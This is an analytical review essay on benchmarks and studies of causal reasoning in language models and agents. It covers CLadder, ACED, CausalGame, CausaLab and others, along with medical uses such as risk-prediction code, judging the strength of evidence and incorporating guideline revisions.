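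*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports the opposite. A 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on one set of causal problems generalised well to CLadder and three other benchmarks. Clarke and colleagues reply that the study didn't check whether the model had learned to reason or learned shortcuts. Since a random forest can do well on CLadder, improvement there is weak evidence for either explanation.

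### Explaining a correlation and advising on it

All these tests use explicitly causal questions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) examines what happens when a user asks the model what to do. Its six scenarios are about firms adopting generative AI, and each includes a finding that doesn't establish causation. In one, consultants who adopted AI tools spent 40% less time writing reports, but the firm may have changed its workflow at the same time.

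Each scenario had an academic version, which gave the finding and asked whether it showed an effect, and a practical version, which asked for management advice. Four models each answered every version ten times, for a total of 480 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored every answer from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem such as confounding or reverse causation. A general remark such as "please consider carefully" wasn't enough.

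In a second experiment, the models answered the practical questions again and then received one more message: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table shows the share of cautious answers.

| Model | Academic question | Request for advice | Advice after the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
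| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

After the reminder, between 71.4% (Gemini) and 100% (GPT-5.5) of the answers that hadn't been cautious became cautious. Okumura concludes that the models can recognise weak causal evidence, but that a tendency to be helpful suppresses this ability when a user wants practical advice.

The academic and practical versions didn't contain the same information. The paper describes them as presenting the same statistics, but its appendix shows that five of the six practical prompts leave the statistics out. In the academic version of one scenario, the model is told that spending on AI correlates with staff cuts (r = 0.61) and asked whether AI causes the cuts. In the practical version, a manager wants to propose AI as a way to cut staff and asks how to structure the argument. The appendix calls the correlation "shared background",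 but every trial ran in a new session, so the model didn't have it when answering the manager, and the answer can't show that the model overlooked a flaw in that evidence.

The rest of the design also limits how far the results generalise. Ten answers to the same prompt show how consistently a model responds to it, but there were only six scenarios, all in Japanese and on one subject. The judge was one of the models under test. Okumura, who also wrote the rubric, scored 50 of the answers without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on 90% of them, but all 50 were practical answers by Claude Opus 4.7.

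### Helpfulness or an accepted premise

The model may be accepting the premise of the request, which is a simpler explanation than suppressed caution. Someone who asks how to introduce AI has already decided to introduce it, or their boss has. In one practical prompt, a supervisor has ordered the whole department to adopt AI, and the user needs an implementation plan. In another, the user wants to adopt AI agents and asks where to start. A human consultant might also answer these questions without discussing confounders.

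Only one practical prompt kept its statistic, and it helps separate the two explanations. In it, a manager describes the 40% reduction in writing time and asks how the firm should judge whether to adopt AI. The models were cautious in 34 of 40 answers, with three of them cautious in all ten and Gemini in four. On the other five prompts, they were cautious in only 1 of 200 answers. This suggests that a request for practical advice is not enough by itself to suppress caution.

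This result favours the accepted-premise explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because the exceptional prompt both includes the evidence and leaves the decision open, while the others do neither. A better experiment would vary these separately, with some prompts that give the 40% figure and ask for a rollout plan, and others that omit it and ask whether to adopt AI at all. If models drop their caution whenever the user asks for a plan, even when the prompt includes the weak evidence, that would support Okumura's explanation. If caution depends mostly on whether the prompt includes the evidence, there may be little suppression to explain.

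The two explanations also overlap, since accepting a user's premise is one way of being helpful, and people who rate answers may reward it. But an adviser shouldn't always accept the premise, because a manager about to cut jobs based on a correlation would want to know that the savings might not appear. Whatever the cause, people who ask these models how to carry out a plan probably won't be told if it rests on a causal mistake.

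The reminder raises scores because it tells the model to consider causal relationships, and the rubric gives points for discussing them. The high scores show that the models can do this when asked, which is consistent with their answers to the academic questions. But a model can get points for mentioning alternative explanations, such as confounding, and still recommend the same plan, so the scores don't show that the advice improved. Okumura also didn't test whether the recommendations met the conditions for acting on a correlation.

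### What a written score predicts about action

A low score on a fair written test is a bad sign for an agent. If a model can't tell whether to compare customers by risk group when the question describes the groups and offers the choice, it is unlikely to work this out unprompted during a long task. A high score is much less informative, because it shows that the model can often do the calculation once someone has framed the problem, chosen the variables and asked about causes. An agent has to do those things itself, and CausalPitfalls scores drop as the hints disappear, which suggests that these steps are a separate source of failure.

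A current model would probably answer correctly if it were given the retention firm's table, including the risk column, and asked for the effect of calling everyone. But if it were an agent with a customer database and an instruction to improve retention by Friday, it might query only calls and departures, and draft a plan to stop calling without looking up who was at risk. We can't infer much from its CLadder score about whether it would check.

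A language model can know something relevant and fail to act on it, even in a very simple setting. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a small model in a text maze correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. Three cases are only illustrations, and avoiding a wall is different from accounting for a confounder, but the maze didn't require the model to infer anything from data.

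Models score less impressively on tests where they have to act than on CLadder. In *CausalGame* (2026), where agents play games that test causal thinking, GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4, about the same as the smaller GPT-5 mini, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6. These scores aren't on a scale comparable with CLadder's percentages, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap between answering and acting. To measure it, testers would have to give the same model the same causal problem both as a question and as a task.

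## Tests in which the agent must intervene

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making that comparison. In one part of the benchmark, the agent gets a causal question about a simulated system and can collect data to answer it. In the other, it gets a system that has stopped working well and must work out for itself what to ask. Several models answer almost all of the simplest questions correctly, but none fully solves even half of the repair problems.

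### A greenhouse with about 25 controls

Each repair problem, or "world", is a hidden structural causal model presented as a production system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward. Something has lowered the system's output. The agent reads a report listing 26 signals it can measure and about 25 controls it can set, all with realistic names, units and ranges. A few controls, called levers, act on the cause. The others relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing.

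In one greenhouse, irrigation runs about 12.1 times a day, but the best setting is 25.6. The under-watering acts through two hidden stages, starving the plants of micronutrients and damaging their leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield above a certain dose. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because all three vary between planting cohorts, which the agent can't see. Setting irrigation to 25.6 raises a typical yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

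The agent has 32 turns and 15 experiments. It can measure 400 units as the system currently runs, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, or run Python code on the data so far. At the end it recommends a fix, and the evaluators simulate that fix on the true objective, which the agent never sees. Write U(a) for the expected value of the objective under the settings a, â for the agent's fix, ∅ for changing nothing, and a* for the best fix that a computer search found. The share of the possible benefit that the agent recovers is

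B(â) = max(0, (U(â) − U(∅)) / (U(a*) − U(∅)))

The fix passes if B is at least 0.9. If the greenhouse yields above were the true objective, an agent that raised the yield to 900 would recover (900 − 690) / (1,040 − 690) = 0.6 of the benefit and fail. It would need to raise the yield to 1,005 to pass.

The agent must also explain the problem by naming the misleading correlates of the outcome, the direction in which each lever works, and a signal that marks the hidden cause. Chen and colleagues count a world as accepted if the fix passes and the explanation scores at least 0.8 out of 1.

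### When the record points the wrong way

The worlds use nine causal structures, each designed to make an agent fail if it picks a fix from correlations without testing it. In one, the confounded reversal, a lever's correlation with the outcome has the opposite sign to its causal effect.

A hypothetical greenhouse shows how this can happen. Half of its beds have poor soil, which the agent can't see. The growers water the good beds 10 times a day and the poor ones 20 times. Each extra daily watering adds 10 grams to a bed's yield and poor soil lowers it by 300, so the good beds yield 800 grams and the poor ones 600. The records therefore link more water to a lower yield, and an agent that trusts them will water less. Watering every bed 10 times a day would lower the average yield from 700 grams to 650, while watering every bed 20 times would raise it to 750. The retention firm's records are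 misleading in the same way.

One experiment with more water and one with less would show whether water is the problem. But an agent that follows the records and tests only less water will see the yield fall and may conclude that water isn't the problem.

The table shows how often three leading models found a passing fix in each structure.

| Structure | What the fix requires | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
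|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | Act on an upstream setting instead of a confounded correlate | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | Compare interventions instead of trusting a filtered record | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | Move a lever against the direction the record suggests | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Surrogate trap | Ignore a control that changes only the reported outcome | 72% | 78% | 72% |
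| Instrument only | Find and dose the one setting that reaches a hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Dose window | Find a dose that is neither too low nor too high | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Synergy pair | Combine two controls that work mainly together | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Competing causes | Fix two independent causes | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Hidden subtype | Treat only the subgroup that benefits, and fix a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

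The models did worst on the last three structures, which require combining fixes. They fixed between 2% and 24% of those worlds on average, compared with between 55% and 63% in the first four structures, where the record or the reported outcome is most directly misleading. The GPT-6 figures come from only six worlds per structure, run three times each, so small differences mean little.

### Answering a question and finding one

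Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on the same 54 repair worlds. GPT-6 Astra gave accepted answers in 43% of the worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%. Astra's fixes passed in 53% of the worlds when judged without the explanations, some of which were wrong.

The simplest questions in the other part of the benchmark include whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of these correctly in at least one agent design. Harder questions ask for all the causes of a variable, or for a treatment that helps without harming a protected group. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% of those right in its best design.

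Success on the questions did not predict success on the repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered up to 90% of the harder questions correctly but repaired almost nothing, whereas GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, answered at most 77% of them correctly. Unlike the systems to be repaired, those in the questions have no hidden variables, and their variables take a few fixed values instead of any number. The difference in scores is therefore not due only to the change from answering to acting, though having to choose what to investigate plausibly contributes.

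### Where investigations stop

The evaluators know the hidden model, so they can grade every experiment as if it were the final recommendation. This shows how far each investigation got. The figures below are from each model's first run.

| Share of worlds in which the agent... | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a true lever on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 55% |
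| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Ran a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Also explained the mechanism | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a useful control and tested it in the right direction. Their failed answers mostly lacked a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 often didn't isolate a useful control, and when it did, it sometimes tested only the unhelpful direction. Testing only the unhelpful direction is what one would expect from an agent that relies on a confounded record to choose which way to move a control.

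Agents that tested a working fix then recommended it in 95% of cases, so they seldom abandoned it for something that looked better in the records. Correlations seem more likely to mislead these agents earlier, when they decide what to test.

### A script that ranks controls by correlation

Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple script with no language model. It takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, and tests the top three in both directions. Then it searches for the best dose of the one or two most effective controls. With the same 15 experiments, it fixed 51% of the 54 worlds, about as many as GPT-6 Astra. On the full set of 540 worlds, it fixed 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5.

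The script does well because it uses correlations only to choose what to test. In a confounded reversal, a lever can have a strong correlation with the wrong sign, but the script still picks it, tests both directions and keeps the one that works. An agent that acted on the correlation without testing would turn the lever the wrong way. Random choices of controls and doses fixed only 13% of the 54 worlds, so the correlation ranking and systematic search together help a lot. A script that first tried to infer a causal graph, then tested the controls next to the outcome in that graph, fixed 46%, slightly fewer than the correlation script.

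The correlation script fixed no worlds with competing causes or hidden subtypes, and about two thirds of the rest. It also explained the mechanism poorly. It searches for one or two good controls, which suits most of these worlds, but an agent doesn't know in advance that this will be enough. Still, an agent that only followed this procedure would have beaten most of the models tested.

### Notes and extra experiments

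The script had a clear advantage over the agents because it kept all its data in memory. The agents saw only the latest result and their own notes from the previous turn, unless they used code to look up earlier data. When GPT-6 Astra was shown its full history, its fix rate rose from 50% to 65% and its acceptance from 41% to 56%. So not seeing that history partly explains why Astra only tied with the script.

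Full history also raised Claude Opus 5.5's fix rate from 39% to 52% and the acceptance rate of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, from 4% to 19%. It made no clear difference to GPT-6.1 Sol. These results come from single runs, and Sol's acceptance rate ranged from 22% to 43% across three runs under the same conditions.

The number of experiments also mattered, at least for Opus 5.5. With 30 experiments instead of 15, its acceptance rose from 17% to 30%. With 8, its fix rate fell from 39% to 26%, although this drop could be chance. More experiments give an agent more chances both to correct a bad first guess and to find the right dose, so it is unclear which kind of error the extra experiments fixed.

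### Drones that survive without an antenna

In *CausalGame*, an agent designs drones by setting the armour of components such as the engine, wings and antenna. It usually starts with records of past flights, but these cover only the drones that survived. It can then fly up to 200 test drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design, which the simulator flies 1,000 times.

Six of the 14 scenarios contain an "antenna trap". In the records, drones with more antenna armour seem to survive better. But a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so the best design leaves the antenna unprotected and lets storms destroy it. If x is the antenna's armour and d the storm damage, the antenna's remaining strength is

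max(0, 50 − d + min(3.5x, 0.8d))

In a storm with d = 60, an unarmoured antenna fails completely and the drone goes silent. With x = 10, the antenna keeps half its strength, which adds 37.5 percentage points to the chance of detection.

The project page of *CausalGame* replays two sessions. One agent suspected that the records were biased and flew the default design again. Every drone in the records had survived, but only 40% of the new batch did. The agent then set the antenna armour to 0, and 85% of that batch survived. Its final design had a survival rate of 92.6%. The other agent played a variant with a Simpson's paradox in the records. It accepted that armour protects the antenna and never tested a value below 20. It settled on 40, which had given 60% survival in its best batch, but its final design had a survival rate of only 34.4%. The drop suggests that this agent also read too much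 into a small sample.

Seven other scenarios hide the effect of electromagnetic interference. Drones that fly low are lost more often because low zones have more interference, but the correlation alone suggests giving them better engines so that they can fly higher. The best design combines a shield with a signal filter, which together block 92.5% of the interference.

### How much the biased records cost

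None of the 30 agents did well on average. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68.0% survival, compared with 49.0% for submitting the initial design unchanged and calculated optima of 78% to 85%. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% when it could act over many turns and 60.1% when it had to write a single program, but Claude Opus 4.7 did better with a single program, at 68.6% against 65.4%.

The averages include two scenarios in which conditions change between the test flights and the final flight, so a design that does well in testing can still fail. Every agent scored below 35% on both. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 74.4% on the other scenarios, so its overall score understates how well it learned from experiments.

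Comparing otherwise similar scenarios gives a more direct measure of the damage from selection bias. When the records included lost drones as well as survivors, average survival rose from 67.2% to 74.3% in the antenna scenario and from 60.4% to 70.8% in the interference scenario. *CausalGame* reports an average gain of 8.7 percentage points for these agents, which acted over many turns. For agents that wrote a single program, the gain was 7.2 points. If the calculated optima of about 82% and 80% are right, the biased records account for roughly half of the multi-turn agents' shortfall in these two scenarios. The optima are approximate, since a few models averaged above 85% on some variants.

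The other half has several possible causes. In 9.7% of the antenna sessions, an agent tried an antenna armour of 5 or less, close to the best value, and then submitted 10 or more. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.5 got 70% survival with an armour of 5 but went back to 10. This looks more like poor record-keeping or a misreading of noisy results than trust in the original records. In 74.4% of the sessions, the agent tried no more than two values for at least one component. The researchers count this as a failure to explore, but with seven components and ten batches, an agent running a controlled experiment would also hold some components fixed.

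The agents' written explanations were much worse than their designs. Language model judges gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. The judges agreed only moderately with each other on this, and an agent could have understood more than it put in a short report. But the low scores fit the view that many of the better designs came from trial and error. Trial and error still relies on experimental evidence, so a poor explanation doesn't show that an agent followed a correlation.

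An accidental leak provided some evidence about whether better information would have changed the agents' choices. In an early version, agents could find the hidden name of their scenario, such as "antenna trap", in the simulator's responses. In sessions where an agent repeated the name in its report, survival averaged 18.5 points higher than after the researchers removed the leak. Such a name is a strong hint about which association not to trust, but it could also have helped in other ways, for example by revealing that conditions would change later.

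### Good predictions from a wrong graph

An agent can predict an outcome well and still not know how to change it. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied spurious tool use) measures the two abilities separately. The agent works in a simulated laboratory with crystals whose properties, such as temperature and radiation, affect each other and a resonance frequency. Each laboratory has a new structural causal model with three to seven variables. The agent gets some earlier measurements and can experiment on one crystal. It must then predict a second crystal's frequency from its other properties, and state which variables cause which.

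In the standard setting with k variables, the agent gets two measurements and 4(k − 1) interventions, so 20 interventions for six variables. An intervention here shifts a property's baseline but leaves the influence of its causes in place, unlike do(X), which removes that influence.

With six variables and only observations, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of laboratories, but its causal graphs had an F1 score of only 0.47 for the arrows between variables. With a mixture of observations and interventions, it predicted correctly in 80% of laboratories and its graphs improved to 0.80. Judging the agent only by its predictions would therefore favor the condition in which its causal graphs were less accurate. Interventions alone gave poor results on both measures, so the observations helped narrow down the possibilities, as they did for the correlation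 script.

Predicting the second crystal's frequency is not a decision, so a wrong graph here doesn't count as acting on a correlation. The task would involve a decision if the agent had to choose which property to change to raise the frequency.

*CausaLab* also shows agents stopping too soon. In laboratories with four and five variables, both successful and failed runs left about half of the interventions unused. Failed runs tended to end with an equation that contradicted the data the agent had already collected. Having the agent check its hypothesis against that data before answering raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on four variables from 48% to 60%.

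### Inference or experimental design

An agent that reaches the wrong conclusion may have misread good evidence or collected bad evidence. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests these separately. The agent must find the direct causes of an outcome in systems whose variables have random strings for names. Given experiments in which one variable changed while the others stayed fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the direct causes exactly in 14 of 15 systems. When the other variables could react to the change, so that the experiments measured total effects, it succeeded in 9 of 15.

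In tests where agents had to collect the evidence themselves, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to experimental design rather than inference. This figure partly reflects how they classify errors. An agent that never tests a variable has no evidence about it to misread, so its mistake always counts as a design error. The comparison of 14 and 9 is stronger evidence that the model could draw the right conclusion from the right experiment.

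An agent can also fail this test and still make a good decision. Suppose a price cut raises sales only by bringing in more visitors. An agent that lists the price cut as a direct cause of sales has an error in its graph, but it can still correctly predict that cutting the price will raise sales.

### Which failures count as acting on a correlation

A low score on any of these benchmarks is not enough to meet the three conditions for acting on a correlation. The drone agent that armoured its antenna comes closest to meeting them, since it cited a misleading correlation as its reason. The leaked names suggest that better information would often change such choices, but nobody reran the drone agent to check.

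Most of the GPT-6 models' failures in ACED look like errors of search or bookkeeping rather than causal reasoning. In a search error, the agent finds a variable that affects the outcome and changes it in the right direction, but misses the right amount or a second cause. In a bookkeeping error, it finds a working fix and loses track of it. Claude Opus 5.5's tests in the wrong direction are more plausibly causal errors, but the trace doesn't record why it chose that direction. Chen and colleagues say that separating failures of causal reasoning, statistics and search would need further controlled experiments.

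Their simulator could support the test proposed for the retention firm, which changes the confounding but not the true effects. If an agent then reversed the direction of its first experiment, that would show the correlation guides its search. If its final recommendation also reversed, even though the agent had enough experiments to find the right answer, it would be acting on the correlation.

These benchmarks can't show how often causal knowledge from text misleads an agent in a real domain. In ACED, the greenhouse and its controls have realistic names, but the designers assigned the causal roles at random, so what a model has read about irrigation is useless. In a real greenhouse, that reading would often help the agent choose the right control before its first experiment. It could also lead the agent to repeat a mistake that many growers have reported as fact, and perhaps to skip the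 experiment that would have revealed the mistake.

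## Medicine and risk prediction

A model's training text is more useful in medicine than in a simulated greenhouse, because thousands of published trials report what treatments do. But an agent can't try fifteen treatments on a patient to check what it learned from that text. It has to rely on text and on records of past care, and both can mislead it.

### How treatment distorts the record

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so in medical records treatment often goes with bad outcomes. For example, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards. A model trained only on wards and outcomes would learn that intensive care is dangerous, just as the retention firm's totals made its calls look harmful.

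Effective treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safe. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known case in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. One model learned from the records that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors, however, considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be in such danger that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. The researchers noticed the pattern because the model's rules were readable. They decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to detect it.

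Invented figures show how this happens. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. If 90% of the asthma patients go to intensive care, their recorded death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, which is lower than the other patients' 10%. The 6.5% rate correctly predicts what will happen if the hospital keeps treating patients the same way. But someone deciding who can do without intensive care needs to know that 20% of the asthma patients would die with ordinary care.

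An analyst could get the 20% by using only the asthma patients who received ordinary care. This works if doctors didn't select those patients for being less ill. It also requires that some asthma patients received ordinary care, because the records couldn't provide the estimate if all of them went to intensive care.

### Writing code to predict risk

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models allow for this when asked to write risk-prediction code. In the child-welfare setting, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child, and the outcome is whether someone reports the child again within six months. An investigation may itself lower that risk. The healthcare setting concerns the effect of enrolling in a programme of extra support on later costs, and the employment setting concerns the effect of job training on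 later earnings.

In each case, the goal is to predict the outcome a person would have without the intervention. Zhang and Coston write this as E[Y(0) | X], where X is what the records show about the person. A model fitted to all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under past practice. Zhang and Coston accepted code that trained only on people who hadn't received the intervention, as well as code that used either of two other standard methods.

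Eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered seven versions of each request, 30 times per version. The basic version described the setting and the data. Another also explained, in plain language, how the intervention affects outcomes and when people will use the predictions. The table shows how often the code estimated the right quantity.

| Setting | Six earlier models, basic request | Six earlier models, with context | Five newer models, basic request | Five newer models, with context |
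|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 51% | 23% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 57% | 2% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 51% | 78% | 99% |

The newer group includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When the request specified the target, the assumption and the method, both groups scored 99% to 100%.

In 57% of their answers to the basic child-welfare request, the newer models mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes but wrote code that did not account for it. About three quarters of those answers warned that the predictions did not show what would happen without an investigation. A careful analyst could act on such a warning, but many might not. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert analysts followed their agent's randomly assigned preference in 86% of choices about how to set up an analysis.

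The high employment score may come partly from memorisation. The employment data are famous among researchers who study causal inference, and the models' training text may include many papers that analyse them correctly. On the basic request, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 30 employment answers right but only 7 of 30 on child welfare, which looks more like recalling a worked example than applying a general rule.

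Some of the failures are less serious than they seem. The basic request doesn't specify which quantity the user wants, and a forecast under present practice is sometimes the right one. Only about 0.9% of the patients in the healthcare data were in the programme, so including them would hardly change most predictions. The 2% score there therefore probably matters less than the 23% for child welfare. Zhang and Coston judged the code without running it, so they did not measure the size of the errors.

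Still, this study comes close to testing the last condition for acting on a correlation, which is that better causal information would change the choice. In the newer models, a few sentences of context changed the choice almost every time. Those sentences also explained what the predictions were for, which may have mattered as much as the causal information.

### Choosing a treatment or copying the doctor

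Predicting risk is only part of choosing a treatment. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, compares two ways to make that choice, using statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. Let x be what the doctor knows about the patient, t the treatment, and u the value to the patient of what follows, including both heart attacks and side effects. A policy π(t | x) gives the probability of choosing each treatment for each kind of patient. Its expected value is

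E_π[U] = Σ_x P(x) Σ_t π(t | x) Σ_u u P(u | do(t), x)

The best policy maximizes this. Finding it requires knowing how each treatment affects each kind of patient and how much each patient minds the possible results. An ideal trial would provide the treatment effects. Observational records can provide them too, but only if they contain every confounder.

An imitator instead looks for the policy closest to π₀, the one the clinicians followed, by minimising a measure of the difference between them, KL(π, π₀). This requires records of patients and prescriptions, but not of what happened to the patients afterwards. Imitation is easier without outcome data, but can fail for the same reason. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes statins on cholesterol level alone. An imitator would learn the habit perfectly without using any data on whether the patients had fewer heart attacks.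 Causal confusion could make it do even worse than the doctors it copies.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a statin cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack from 12% to 9% and has a 10% chance of causing muscle pain. If a heart attack counts as −100 and muscle pain as −10, the expected value is −12 without the drug and −10 with it, so the patient should take it. For a patient who minds muscle pain four times as much, the expected value with the drug is −13, so it isn't worth taking. An imitator given the same medical details for both patients would treat them alike.

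Real decisions rarely follow the formula in full. Trials usually report an average effect on one outcome, so doctors combine that with an estimate of the patient's risk, or follow a guideline that recommends a statin above a cutoff such as 10%. Weisenthal points out that the usual risk calculator comes from observational data and estimates P(y | x), which is not the risk under a chosen treatment. Imitation also has some value, since the doctors may have followed good evidence, and departing from standard practice can cause problems of its own. One can combine the two aims by maximising

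E_π[U] − λ d(π, π̂)

where π̂ is the imitator's policy, d measures the distance from it, and λ sets how much a departure costs. Chatbot training also combines imitation with a reward, but the reward is for a good answer, not a healthy patient, so a system that is excellent at chat may still choose treatments badly.

A chatbot may also receive less information about a patient than its training records contained. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained on full histories and laboratory results that later receives only a message such as "I feel dizzy". Comparing treated and untreated patients who describe themselves in the same words would be biased, because their doctors also saw the laboratory results and prescribed accordingly. The paper proposes first estimating the drug's effect from the full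 records. A language model then writes the message that each recorded patient might have sent, and the system learns the average effect among patients with similar messages. This removes the bias only if the invented messages resemble real ones.

### Judging the strength of a study

An agent that relies on published research has to distinguish studies it can trust from those it can't. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, built questions from 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a treatment. One question was whether observational studies and randomised trials had given different results. GPT-5 answered it correctly 59.1% of the time, but its F1 score for detecting a disagreement was only 0.13. GPT-4o had written the reference answers, and GPT-5 answered from memory, without the review. The result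 therefore shows that GPT-5 seldom remembered such conflicts, but leaves open whether it would miss one between two studies it was given.

On the main questions, which were about whether treatments work, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 59.1% for the least-cited reviews to 79.1% for the most-cited. The age of the reviews did not explain the difference. A model that learned from text would be expected to know frequently repeated findings best. This is useful when those findings are right, but citations don't measure the strength of evidence.

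Models can also misjudge studies they have just read. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about the reviews' conclusions. In this test, called MedEvidence, the models had to say whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, whether its effect was uncertain, or whether there was too little data. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, with 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain", and telling them to consider each study's design did not make them more sceptical of weak findings.

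Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 got 92% of questions right when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, compared with 41% when none did. They take this as a lack of scepticism, but the comparison is partly circular because they counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 reached the right answer from that study alone. The 41% is arguably a good result, since the model answered those questions correctly from the full set of studies despite answering them wrongly from each study alone.

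Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models contain information about the strength of evidence that their answers don't reflect. The study used 20,611 medical claims, each assigned one of four evidence grades, and 22 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations picked the right grade 47% of the time. When asked directly, the models picked it about 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

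The 47% is weak evidence, because almost half of the test claims had the grade "low" and always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%. The classifier's ranking of the claims is better evidence. It correlated with the true grades at 0.37, compared with about zero for the models' own answers. But the classifier relied mostly on wording and did not generalize to new topics or grading systems. Most of the grades came from sorting trials into the top, middle and bottom of one database. The classifier could learn that convention from over 14,000 examples, whereas the models saw at most eight.

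GPT-5 dates from August 2025, the MedEvidence models are older, and the June 2026 study of activations used small models rather than leading commercial ones, so today's leading models may have less of this weakness. But the models' sources also make the task harder, because guidelines sometimes make stronger causal claims than the studies they cite.

### When a trial overturns a treatment

Sometimes better evidence shows that an accepted treatment does harm. Doctors once thought that keeping blood sugar under tight control helped critically ill patients, until the NICE-SUGAR trial found that it increased deaths. A model may have read more advice written before such a trial than after it.

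*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would accept current advice and reject outdated advice in 4,290 invented cases, mostly about HIV and diabetes. GPT-4o accepted current advice 90% of the time but rejected outdated advice only 39.5% of the time, and it often endorsed both. The researchers wrote the "outdated" advice themselves by altering current guidelines, so the models' training text may never have contained it. The results look more like a general tendency to agree than a preference for outdated advice. The models tested are also now old.

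*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test, based on 1,709 real revisions to medical guidelines. Fourteen models were given each old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline and had to write the new recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but fully incorporated the revision in only 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5% on the same three measures.

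Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between recognising a revision and fully incorporating it. Some gap is inevitable, since fully incorporating a change requires both recognising it and getting every detail right. But the missing details can matter. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, chosen to include many failures, and found that 61 of the 144 incomplete ones were clinically wrong. A common mistake was leaving out a condition on who should get the treatment.

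Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers still contained outdated content. The rate was higher, at about 10%, when a revision changed how strongly the guideline recommended something or which patients it covered. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the overall rate to 4.3%. A model given the new evidence therefore usually drops the old advice, and the greater danger is probably that it won't be given the evidence.

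### What happened in clinics

Field studies can show whether these weaknesses affect patients. The largest such study comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who still makes the decision. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

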